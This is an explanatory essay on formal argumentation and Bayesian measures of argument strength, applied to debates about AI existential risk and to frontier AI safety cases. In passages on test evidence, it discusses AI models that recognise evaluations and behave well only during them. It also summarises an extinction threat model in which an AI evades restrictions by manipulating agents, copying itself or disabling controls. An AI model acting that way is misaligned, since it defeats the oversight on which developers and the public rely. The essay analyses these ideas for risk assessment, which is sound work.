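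Modgil and Prakken illustrate this with someone who believes that John was in Holland Park one morning and infers that he was in London. The inference is strict, because the park is in London. Jan, however, claims to have met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. This undermines the argument, meaning that it attacks a premise. The speaker then supports the premise with a memory of seeing John while jogging in the park. "John was in the park" is now the conclusion of a defeasible step, and Jan's testimony rebuts it. Finally, John turns out to be a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning, and Jan is his friend. This gives Jan a reason to lie, which undercuts the step from his testimony to its truth.

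Nobody in this exchange can attack the step from the park to London. Another example shows the problem with allowing such attacks. A man's ring suggests that he is married, and his love of parties suggests that he is a bachelor. Each conclusion strictly implies that the other is false. If people could attack these strict consequences directly, Dung's rules could allow us to accept both "married" and "bachelor" while rejecting what follows from each. ASPIC+ avoids this by directing the attack at the earlier, defeasible steps.

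A critic of the evolution argument could undermine the premise that training resembles selection, undercut the inference by arguing that developers will correct unwanted goals, or rebut the conclusion with evidence that training instils the intended goals. Deductivists like Groarke would treat all this uncertainty as doubt about the premises. Modgil and Prakken follow Pollock in holding that grounds can rationally support a claim without entailing it.

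In ASPIC+, making an argument valid can protect it from an objection that would have defeated the original. Undermining and rebutting attacks fail if the attacker is weaker than its target, but undercutting attacks succeed regardless of strength. Suppose someone makes the evolution argument valid by adding a linking premise. The objection about developers then becomes an attack on that premise, and it fails if users rank the premise as stronger than the objection. If they enter the premise as an axiom, nobody can attack it.

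Users must also decide how to compare the strength of whole arguments. In one of Modgil and Prakken's examples, a professor snores in a university library. Snoring is misbehaviour, and people who misbehave may be denied access, but professors may not be. Suppose the rule about denying access is the strongest and the one about snoring is the weakest. The professor loses access under the last-link principle, which compares the arguments' final defeasible rules, but keeps it under the weakest-link principle, which compares the weakest element of each argument.

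Some people favour judging arguments about legal rules by their last link, as in the library example, and arguments about facts by their weakest link. Suppose a fitness lover was born in Scotland. People born in Scotland are probably Scottish, and Scots probably like whisky, but fitness lovers probably don't. If the step from birthplace to being Scottish is the most doubtful, that doubt should weaken the whole argument that this person likes whisky. By this reasoning, we should judge forecasts about AI by their weakest link. But on the usual version of that principle, a forecast with ten equally doubtful steps is as strong as a forecast with only one such step, whereas Adams's bound gets worse with each uncertain premise.

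### Carneades and the burden of proof

In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) resolve deadlocks by giving each claim a standard of proof. Their computer model includes three standards, though they do not claim that any matches a real legal standard. In the model, an argument is "defensible" if all its premises hold.

| Standard | What the claim needs | Result if two defensible arguments tie |
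|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | A defensible argument in favour | Acceptable |
| Best argument | A defensible argument in favour that outranks every defensible one against | Not acceptable |
| Dialectical validity | A defensible argument in favour and none against | Not acceptable |

The model treats Walton's critical questions as extra premises. Questions that a critic only has to ask become assumptions, and questions that the critic has to back with evidence become exceptions.

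Gordon and colleagues test the model on a murder trial. One witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and another says the defendant had time to run away. If their evidence has equal weight, the claim of self-defence succeeds in a criminal court, where the prosecution has to disprove it, but fails in a civil court, where the defendant has to prove it.

The same feature could have alarming results for AI. Suppose a company argues for releasing a model because users will benefit. Critics argue against release because the model has unwanted goals, but the evidence on whether it has them is evenly balanced. Under the best-argument standard, the claim about unwanted goals is not acceptable, so the critics' argument fails and the argument for release wins unopposed, however strong the critics' argument would be if its premise held. Under Dung's grounded rule, an argument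 against release that was at least as strong as the one for it would leave the matter undecided.

Gordon and colleagues defend this behaviour, which logicians call ambiguity blocking. In their view, whoever had to prove the disputed claim has failed, and the claim should carry no further weight. This is sensible if people have thought about who should have the burden of proof. A regulator who wanted the tie to block the release instead could require the argument for release to include the premise that the model has no unwanted goals.

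### Giving each argument a number

Other researchers replace Dung's in-or-out verdict with a score, which *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes as a more fine-grained approach. One common formula, called the weighted h-categoriser, appears in *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (2022):

score of an argument = its starting weight ÷ (1 + the sum of its attackers' scores)

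Suppose A, B, C and D each have a starting weight of 1. Nothing attacks D, so it scores 1. C then scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, B scores 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, and A scores 1 ÷ (1 + 0.67) = 0.6. Without D, A scored 0.67. Adding D removed A from the grounded extension, but it lowers A's score here by only about 0.07. Reinstatement is also incomplete, because A stays below 1 even when the objection to it is well answered.

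A different formula counts only the highest-scoring attacker. If two unattacked objections, each with a weight of 1, target the same argument, that argument scores 0.33 by the first formula and 0.5 by the second. Someone who thinks critics of the evolution argument keep making the same point in different words might prefer the second formula, while the first is more natural if the objections are independent.

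The starting weights are also a choice. According to *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025), a weight can represent an argument's trustworthiness or how certain its premises are. These may differ widely for the evolution argument, because its facts about humans are much more secure than the step from humans to AI. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) proposes calculating the weight from the strengths of both the premises and the inference rules, so that a doubtful step would affect the weight.

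The scores are not probabilities. If Fast and Slow each start at 1 and attack only each other, both end up with about 0.62. The two forecasts cannot both be true, so their probabilities could not add up to more than 1, as these scores do.

### ArgGYM

Once the arguments and attacks are specified, a computer program can work out the consequences exactly. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026) uses such exact results to test how well language models reason with defeasible arguments. The benchmark contains 1,440 problems in the ASPIC+ format. Almost all are purely symbolic, with names like "ls2" for claims, so models cannot rely on background knowledge about the world.

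Six of the twelve tasks require analysis. The model has to translate a description into formal rules, trace the support for a claim, explain why a claim fails, judge which claims stand, repeat that judgement under different acceptance rules, or predict what an update will change. In the other six, it has to alter the theory to produce a given result by adding preferences, attacking one claim, defending another, doing both at once, or constructing a counterargument with or without new strict rules.

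A program called PyArg supplies or checks the correct answers. When a model proposes changes, the program applies them and recalculates which claims stand, so an unexpected solution can still count if it isn't too long. Deveci and colleagues compared PyArg with a separately written program on 11,400 theories, and the two agreed on the status of every claim. The main score counts only completely correct answers. The table gives each model's result at its best setting.

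| Model | All twelve tasks | Explaining why a claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 39.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.3% | 25.8% |

The researchers did not test Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so the top score may not be the best that current AI can do. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash had trouble explaining why claims fail, though it earned 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit. It usually found most of the relevant attacks but often got some detail wrong. One missed attack can matter a great deal, as D did for the evolution argument. The model solved 92.9% of the problems that used the last-link principle but only 71.8% of those that used the weakest-link principle. The two sets contained different problems, so the principle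 may not explain the whole gap.

Training on newly generated problems raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 20.4% to 53.3% on a separate test set. Most of the gain came from tasks that involved altering a theory, where its score rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, compared with a rise from 16.4% to 26.6% on the analysis tasks. Its results on tests in ordinary language were mixed. On Belief-R, which tests whether models revise an earlier conclusion when new evidence calls for it, the model almost never did so before training and did no better afterwards.

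## Measuring argument strength with probability

A model that made no mistakes on ArgGYM would correctly identify which claims survive their objections, but its answers wouldn't show how confident anyone should be in them. Many philosophers and psychologists use probability to measure that confidence. They take a Bayesian approach, treating an argument's premises as evidence and asking how learning them should change a person's credence in the conclusion.

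### Two kinds of strength

People call an argument strong when its premises make the conclusion probable, or when they make it *more* probable than it was before. In an example from Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021), a figure has a 0.67 probability of being white and a 0.33 probability of being black. Learning that the figure is a circle changes both probabilities to 0.5. The two colours are then equally probable, even though the new information was evidence for black and against white.

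The difference matters for AI because people start from different credences. Someone who is already 95% sure that AIs will have unwanted goals will still be 95% sure after hearing an irrelevant argument for that conclusion. For that person, the conclusion is very probable given the premises, even though the premises didn't make it more probable. Adams's bound and Carlsmith's 5% both concern how probable a conclusion is, so neither measures how much the premises raise its probability.

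Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of strength. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.20, for example, gives odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. If H is the conclusion, E is the evidence and "|" means "given", then

Pr(H | E) / Pr(not H | E) = Pr(H) / Pr(not H) × Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | not H).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the conclusion. The difference measure is simpler. It is the conclusion's new probability minus its old one, Pr(H | E) − Pr(H).

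These measures can disagree about which of two arguments is stronger, as the made-up figures below illustrate.

| | Argument 1 | Argument 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the conclusion beforehand | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 4 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.27 | 0.075 |
| Rise | 0.07 | 0.055 |

Argument 1 is stronger by the difference measure, while argument 2 is stronger by the likelihood ratio. Argument 2 has much better evidence, but its conclusion was initially so improbable that it remains unlikely even after its odds quadruple.

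### Separating an argument from prior belief

There are many more measures. *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) compares eight, using four cases that each measure ranks in a different order. The evidence raises a conclusion's probability from 0.02 to 0.32, from 0.15 to 0.48, from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.70 to 0.98. The evidence is strongest in the case that starts at 0.15 by the difference measure, but in the case that starts at 0.02 by the likelihood ratio.

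The likelihood ratio is the best of these measures for structural assessment, which sets aside how believable the conclusion was before the argument. Suppose a pessimist gives the conclusion a probability of 0.50, an optimist gives it 0.02, and both accept that the argument has a likelihood ratio of 4. The pessimist's probability rises to 0.80 and the optimist's to about 0.075. By the difference measure, the argument is over five times as strong for the pessimist, even though they agree on its likelihood ratio and still disagree only because they started with different probabilities.

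The likelihood ratio also works well for valid arguments. Crupi and colleagues report that the philosopher Branden Fitelson requires a measure to give its highest score whenever the evidence entails the conclusion. For a valid argument, the denominator of the ratio is zero, so the ratio is infinite. (A rescaled version, which ranks arguments in the same order, gives a score of 1.) The difference measure fails this requirement. If a conclusion already has a probability of 0.95, even a valid argument whose premises are certain can raise it by only 0.05, which is less than the increase from argument 2.

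Fitelson noted that, of the measures anyone had proposed, only the likelihood ratio and its equivalents met this requirement along with another basic one. Crupi and colleagues then offered a rival, which they call Z. When evidence raises a conclusion's probability, Z is the share of the remaining doubt that it removes:

Z = (Pr(H | E) − Pr(H)) / (1 − Pr(H)).

Z also gives every valid argument a score of 1. The case for Z uses an example with playing cards. A card can't be both an ace and a face card, so each fact rules out the other. It therefore seems that each should count equally against the other, even when the information comes from machines that are right only 95% of the time. Z satisfies this symmetry, but the likelihood ratio doesn't.

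For arguments about AI, however, using Z makes the result depend on prior belief again. The argument with a ratio of 4 removes 60% of the pessimist's doubt but only about 6% of the optimist's. Z is a reasonable measure of how far an argument has moved a particular person towards certainty, but it is less useful when people with different starting points want to assess the argument itself.

Even the likelihood ratio does not measure how well supported the premises are. Tod's circular argument, "Lia is smart, so Lia is smart", has an infinite ratio but gives nobody a reason to accept its premise.

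### A likelihood ratio for the evolution argument

The conclusion of the evolution argument can be stated as the claim that training usually produces AIs with unintended aims. The evidence is that humans, the only products of natural selection able to understand genetic fitness, do not pursue it. Because everyone already knows this, anyone assessing the argument has to estimate how surprising it would be to someone who didn't.

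Suppose first that natural selection and AI training follow the same pattern, and that "usually" means 80% of the time. If such processes usually produce unintended aims, there was an 80% chance that humans would turn out as they did. If they usually produce the intended aims, the chance was 20%. The likelihood ratio is 4, enough to raise someone's confidence that such processes usually produce unintended aims from 50% to 80%.

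But critics like MacAskill and Pope think that humans turned out this way for reasons specific to evolution, such as the fact that nobody examined or corrected the results. If they are right, the human case was very likely, say 95%, whatever AI training usually does. A person who is unsure whether the pattern is shared should average over the two possibilities. The table does this with the same made-up figures, assuming that whether the pattern is shared is independent of how training usually turns out.

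| Credence that the pattern is shared | Chance of the human case if training usually gives unintended aims | Chance if it usually gives intended ones | Likelihood ratio | New credence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 75% | 0.84 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 25% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.2 | 54% |

The ratio falls quickly because evidence that people would expect anyway gives them little reason to change their minds. Someone who gives the critics an even chance of being right should treat the evolution argument as fairly weak evidence. Calling the argument "invalid" or "defeated" would not convey that it still gives its conclusion some support.

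Squirrels add almost no evidence, because their failure to pursue fitness was practically certain on either view, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares would need a ratio of 99 to get from 50% to 99%, and even 99% is less than the book's "vanishingly unlikely" suggests. The human case alone could supply that ratio only if the pattern were certainly shared and "usually" meant 99% of the time.

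### When absence of evidence is evidence

Logic textbooks have long listed some forms of argument as fallacies. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, argue that many of these forms can be strong or weak depending on their content, and that probability explains the difference. One example is the argument from ignorance, which infers that something is true because nobody has shown otherwise. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a very weak argument, but "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be a good one if people have looked properly.

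Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare how convincing positive and negative test results should be. A test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects a problem when there is one, and its selectivity is the chance that it detects none when there is none. If a problem is initially as likely as not, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Many clinical and psychological tests meet these conditions, which helps to explain why people usually trust positive evidence more.

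The same reasoning applies to an AI developer who says, "Our model passed the test for unwanted goals, so it has none." Suppose the test catches 70% of models with unwanted goals and passes 90% of those without them. If the model was 50% likely to have unwanted goals before the test, failing makes it 87.5% likely that it has them, while passing makes it 75% likely that it has none. The developer's argument is reasonable, but weaker than the one a critic could have made if the model had failed.

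To test whether ordinary people reason this way, Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on four subjects, including cloning and the privatisation of public transport. In each, one person presented an argument to a listener. The researchers varied whether the argument was positive or negative, whether the evidence came from a reliable source, and how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion. Participants rated how convinced the listener should now be, from 0 to 10.

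| What varied | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Reliable or unreliable source | 5.58 or 3.21 |
| Positive or negative argument | 4.53 or 4.27 |
| Stronger or weaker prior belief | 4.47 or 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction Bayes' rule predicts. But two were tiny, and anyone who thinks people should trust good sources would have predicted the large one without using Bayes' rule. The experiment shows that people respond to the right factors, but it doesn't show that they give each factor the right weight.

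A second experiment, with 72 students, tested arguments closer to the one about ghosts, in which someone infers that a thing exists because nobody has said it doesn't. Hahn and colleagues use the example of a staff picnic to show when this inference is reasonable. If the organiser says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming", this means little when nobody has replied yet but a lot when everyone else has. The participants' ratings varied in a similar way. Arguments of this form averaged 3.36 out of 10 across four topics, but the one that a book was on a library shelf because the electronic catalogue didn't indicate otherwise averaged 6.16.

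"Nobody has proved that superintelligence can't be controlled, so it can be" has the same form as the argument about ghosts. Its strength depends on how hard people have tried to find such a proof and whether they would have found one if it existed. The same is true of "nobody has shown how to control superintelligence, so it can't be done". Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof puts the burden on pessimists, but their failure to meet it would be evidence of safety only if proof of a real danger would probably be available by now.

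### Adding critical questions

Probability can settle how much a partly satisfactory answer to a critical question should count, which Walton's method leaves open. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) puts the questions about expert opinion into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain claims so that changing the probability of one changes the probabilities of the others.

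A simple version uses the same averaging as the evolution argument. Suppose a competent expert would call a model unsafe 80% of the time if it was unsafe and 20% of the time if it was safe, a ratio of 4. An incompetent expert would call it unsafe half the time in either case, a ratio of 1. If a critic raises enough doubt to make competence and incompetence equally likely, the warning's ratio falls to 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.9, so the critic's question weakens the argument without defeating it. The ratio rises again if the expert turns out to have the right qualifications, because these are evidence of competence, though someone who already knew the expert was competent would learn nothing from them.

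Probability also reveals a weakness in some schemes. Walton's argument from sign has the premise that one thing is generally true when another is. If most new software contains mistakes, then software released on a Tuesday generally contains mistakes, but the day of the week is no reason to expect them. The argument's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, even though it has the right form and its conclusion is probable.

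The two methods complement each other. A list of questions may remind people to ask about an expert's honesty, and the network then calculates how much the answer matters, though somebody still has to provide the probabilities.

### Which measure fits people's judgements?

People could find likelihood ratios too unnatural to be of much use. Crupi and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Tentori and others in 2007, that tested this with two urns. One held 30 black balls and 10 white, and the other held 15 black and 25 white. For each of 26 participants, the researchers secretly chose an urn at random and drew ten balls without putting any back. After each draw, the participant judged how strongly the result supported or undermined the claim that the balls came from a particular urn.

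For example, the probability of drawing a black ball first is 0.75 from the first urn and 0.375 from the second, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The researchers calculated each measure's value for every draw and compared it with the participants' judgements. The table shows the average correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Measure | Judgements about the first urn | Judgements about the second urn |
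|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Likelihood ratio (rescaled) | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Difference | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Probability of the conclusion after the draw | 0.488 | 0.508 |

The participants' judgements followed the impact of the evidence more closely than the probability of the conclusion, so they seem to have understood the difference between the two kinds of strength. Z and the likelihood ratio both matched the judgements well. The small gap between them was statistically reliable for only one of the urns, and only barely, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer Z to the likelihood ratio.

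People may even be better at judging the impact of evidence than the probability of a hypothesis. In *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016) asked for both kinds of judgement about the same materials and found that judgements of impact were more accurate and more consistent over time. This suggests asking people who argue about AI how much a particular argument should change someone's mind before asking for their overall probability of disaster.

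All the usual measures depend only on how probable the various combinations of evidence and conclusion are. In *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, Tentori, Crupi and Osherson found that people's judgements also depend on uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In the urn experiment, the participants knew exactly how many balls of each colour there were. Nobody has such information about superintelligence, so people who write down the same likelihood ratio may reasonably differ in how much they rely on it.

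### Likelihoods without a track record

Doctors can estimate a test's sensitivity by trying it on patients whose condition they already know. Researchers can do something similar with AI, for example by giving models unwanted goals and checking whether a test detects them. If the developer's figure of 70% came from such a trial, it would be a good guide to models like those in the trial, but a more capable model might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasted.

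The possibility that a model recognises the test makes a pass much weaker evidence. Suppose that 90% of models without unwanted goals pass, and that the test catches 70% of models with them. The other 30% pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.30, or 3, in favour of the model having no unwanted goals. If half the probability of unwanted goals belongs to models that always recognise the test and therefore pass, the chance that a model with unwanted goals passes rises from 30% to 65%, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. The ratio falls even though the test result is the same, because the calculation now includes another explanation for that result.

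A conclusion can be false in many ways. Any estimate of how probable the evidence is if the conclusion is false must average over all of them, including those nobody has thought of, and give more weight to the more plausible ones. The likelihood ratio therefore depends partly on prior beliefs. Two people can agree about how every kind of model would behave in a test and still arrive at different ratios because one thinks deceptive models are more common.

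A theoretical model could replace some of this guesswork. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would need in order to evaluate one argument for extinction. The argument is that people will specify an AI's goals imperfectly, that an AI pursuing almost any such goal to the extreme would tear up its surroundings for resources, that humans could not survive this, and that a powerful enough AI would get around any restrictions. They take no position on whether the argument is correct.

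Their method is to look for features that a model must have if the argument is to be tested at all. They explain it with a rocket aimed straight at the Moon. A critic says that it will miss because the Moon moves, and no model with a stationary Moon could show whether the critic is right, however accurate the rest of it was. For the argument about extinction, they conclude that a model needs at least the following:

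- Human concepts such as harm must arise from simpler parts. A model in which the AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" would be useless.
- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be a realistic way round restrictions, such as manipulating other agents, making copies of itself, disabling the restrictions or exploiting something its designers did not know about.
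- The designers of the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate.

To prove anything, experts would also have to work out the AI's best strategy. They can do this for simple games and some versions of poker, but not for the real world. Each of the other requirements makes the model more complicated, so a model that met them all might be too complicated to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the dynamics behind extinction risk might be undetectable with current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

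That would be a serious obstacle to calculating likelihoods for this argument, but it would not make the likelihood ratio 1, which would mean the argument gives its conclusion no support. The researchers acknowledge that a model nobody can solve may still be useful for experiments. More modest conclusions are easier to investigate. Step 4 of the evolution argument, for example, doesn't mention extinction, and researchers can already measure how often training gives present-day systems unintended aims. Estimates for much more capable AIs would still depend on judgement, so wide ranges would be more honest than single numbers.

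### Ten arguments from shared evidence

If two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the conclusion is true, their likelihood ratios can simply be multiplied. Otherwise, the ratio for the second has to take the first into account:

Pr(E₂ | H and E₁) / Pr(E₂ | not H and E₁).

Treating overlapping arguments as independent can make a credence far too high. Suppose someone starts with a 1% credence in disaster and hears ten arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the ten ratios gives 1,024, which raises the credence to 91%. But if the ten arguments only restate two independent considerations, the combined ratio is 4 and the credence rises to about 4%.

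This is a practical problem for *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), a collection by the research group AI Impacts. One argument is that humans dominate other species because of their superior abilities, so AI with even greater abilities will dominate humans. Another is that people will hand most decisions to AIs because AIs will be better at making them. A third is that developers will build highly competent AIs with goals at odds with human welfare. All three assume that AI will become much more capable than people. Anyone who accepts that assumption because of one argument should not count it again when weighing the others. According to a note to the collection, the arguments often do not use independent evidence.

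The argument from expert opinion depends on the others in another way, because experts have presumably heard many of the same arguments. Their opinion is useful to someone who has not studied those arguments, but it adds less for a reader who already knows the experts' reasons and has assessed them carefully. Optimists have to be just as careful, since ten examples of technologies that people learned to control may all depend on the first accidents having left survivors.

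AI Impacts invited readers to vote on whether they found each argument compelling. In the online discussion, a reader who wanted to give numerical answers pointed out that the same evidence changes people's probabilities by different amounts depending on where they start. Doubling the odds takes someone from 50% to 67%, but from 99% to only 99.5%. Another participant suggested asking what probability of catastrophe readers would give if they had seen only one argument, and thought asking for likelihood ratios "isn't great" because the ratios were not conditionally independent.

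Although this is a good reason not to multiply the likelihood ratios together, they are still worth asking for. A reader can estimate the ratio for one argument on its own, and that would show how strong the reader found it. The suggested alternative mixes the argument's strength with the reader's prior belief. A reader who answered 5% might have started at 1% and found the argument strong, or started at 5% and not changed their mind.

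The word "compelling" was also ambiguous. One reader complained to AI Impacts that the poll did not distinguish between existential risk being possible and being likely. An argument could have a high likelihood ratio for the first claim and a low one for the second, so two readers who agreed on both ratios might still vote differently.

### How far do arguments move people?

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried the arguments on the American public. Over four rounds, about 570 people estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or a similar loss of human power, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rise was about 1.3%, from an initial average of 24%.

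One group read a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. A commenter suggested that this was because it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. The argument was meant to worry people, but that figure would have given anyone with a higher estimate a sensible reason to lower it.

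Grace called the poll small and scrappy, and the way people entered their answers also affected the results. Still, the control argument is a reason not to treat people's ratings as a measure of an argument's quality.

A longer presentation had more effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard. Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and answered objections. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimated probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Someone whose own estimate rose from the first figure to the second would be treating the whole event as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

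Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. We would expect a difference like this from Bayes' rule, because experts had already taken familiar arguments into account. But newcomers may also be easier to persuade with bad arguments, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations. There was no control talk, the audience had chosen to attend, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

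A 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have made the others more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about safety.

Experienced forecasters can discuss AI risk at length and still disagree. One project asked people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it to investigate together why they disagreed. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments heard during the project.

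The concerned group moved 250 times as far as the sceptics by the difference measure, but the two groups moved by similar amounts in terms of odds. The sceptics' odds rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter. These are changes in group medians, so they do not show how far any individual moved. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. An argument would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move a typical sceptic to the concerned group's final view. The evolution argument has a ratio of at most 4, using the figures above.

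## Safety cases: must each step be deductive?

Someone has to decide whether to release a model even while forecasters disagree about the long-term risk from AI. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation often support decisions like this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

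The main claim of a safety case is that a system will behave acceptably once people are using it, but the evidence comes from existing designs, records and tests. People must decide whether to use the system before they can see whether the claim is true. The case therefore needs steps from what engineers have observed to what will happen, and engineers disagree about how strong those steps must be.

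### A case that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is too bad at hacking to be dangerous. They call this an inability argument, because it says that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. Here is a shortened version that follows only one of the template's several lines of attack:

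- The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it.
  - Conventional attacks using the model pose no unacceptable risk.
    - The model cannot make a technically minded non-expert as good as an apprentice security professional at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
      - It scores below the apprentice's level on tests of finding flaws. *Evidence: test results and an independent review.*
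      - It scores below the apprentice's level on tests of exploiting flaws. *Evidence: the same.*
  - Novel attacks using the model pose no unacceptable risk. *Evidence: monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency plan.*

The tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Whenever Goemans and colleagues divide a claim this way, they add a side claim to justify the division, for example that the tests are a good guide to real attacks.

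The template is now mainly useful as an example of structure. In 2024, it could still describe inability as the simplest and best understood argument for safety. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) expect such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. Even in 2024, nobody presented them as proofs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a similar sketch and warns that a real case built this way might be neither sufficient nor sound.

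### One step, two versions

Many safety engineers follow Toulmin in accepting a step if the subclaims strongly support the claim above them. They call such a step inductive. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who work on safety-critical systems, think that reasoning steps should be deductive wherever possible, so that the subclaims guarantee the claim. They think every inductive step contains an unstated doubt, because a step that left no doubt would be deductive. Nobody knows how large that doubt is, and it may hide a defeater that would invalidate the whole case.

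Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, illustrate the difference with the claim that a company tested its software soundly. The claim has three subclaims:

1. The method for deciding whether the software passed each test is sound.
2. The test procedure is sound.
3. The software that the company tested is the software that people will use.

An inductive version of the step needs no further claim, but the deductive version needs a side claim that nothing else could make the testing unsound. The author has to support that claim with evidence, such as a systematic search for other ways testing goes wrong.

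The extra work could matter a great deal if someone reused this step for an AI model. If the model recognised the tests and behaved well only during them, all three subclaims could be true and the test results would still be worthless. Someone writing an inductive version could easily overlook this. Having to defend the side claim would give them a reason to check for it, though they might still miss it.

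In symbols, the deductive step is

side claim → (subclaims → claim).

This has the same shape as Verheij's formula for a warrant, W → (D → C). But Bloomfield and Rushby read the arrows as the "if … then" of elementary logic, which makes the formula equivalent to

(side claim and subclaims) → claim.

As Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out, the side claim is therefore logically just another subclaim.

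They do not require deduction at the bottom of the tree, where evidence is linked to the first claim. People must judge how well the evidence supports that claim, with the help of confirmation measures such as the likelihood ratio. Suppose testers report that a system "passed 1,000 tests". An unreliable system would also pass 1,000 tests eventually if the testers ignored its failures. The claim should be that the system passed 1,000 tests in a row and that the testers saw no other failures, because an unreliable system would be much less likely to produce that result.

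Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach natural language deductivism, a name Govier originally meant as a criticism. They think deductivism suits safety cases because a decision to put a dangerous system into use should leave no credible doubt unexamined. They don't defend it as an account of everyday argument.

### Has the doubt gone?

Adding a side claim does not remove any doubt by itself. It moves the doubt from the step to a premise, as the linking premise did in the evolution argument. An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance that something else made the tests unsound will be 90% sure of the side claim, and no surer of the conclusion than before.

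Adding a premise to make a step deductive is worthwhile if people can investigate the premise. They can investigate "nothing else could make the testing unsound" by looking for other problems with the testing, but "if the subclaims are true, the claim is true" gives them nothing specific to look for. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow "something missing here" as a temporary side claim. This placeholder makes the step formally deductive without any evidence, and serves only to remind the author that the step is unfinished.

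Goemans and colleagues' template shows how an argument can move uncertainty from one claim to another without reducing it. They divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. A novel attack is defined as one that isn't conventional, so they regard the side claim that the two groups cover every attack as logically true and give no evidence for it. The argument now covers every attack, but all the uncertainty about unknown attacks is in the claim about novel ones, and nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of.

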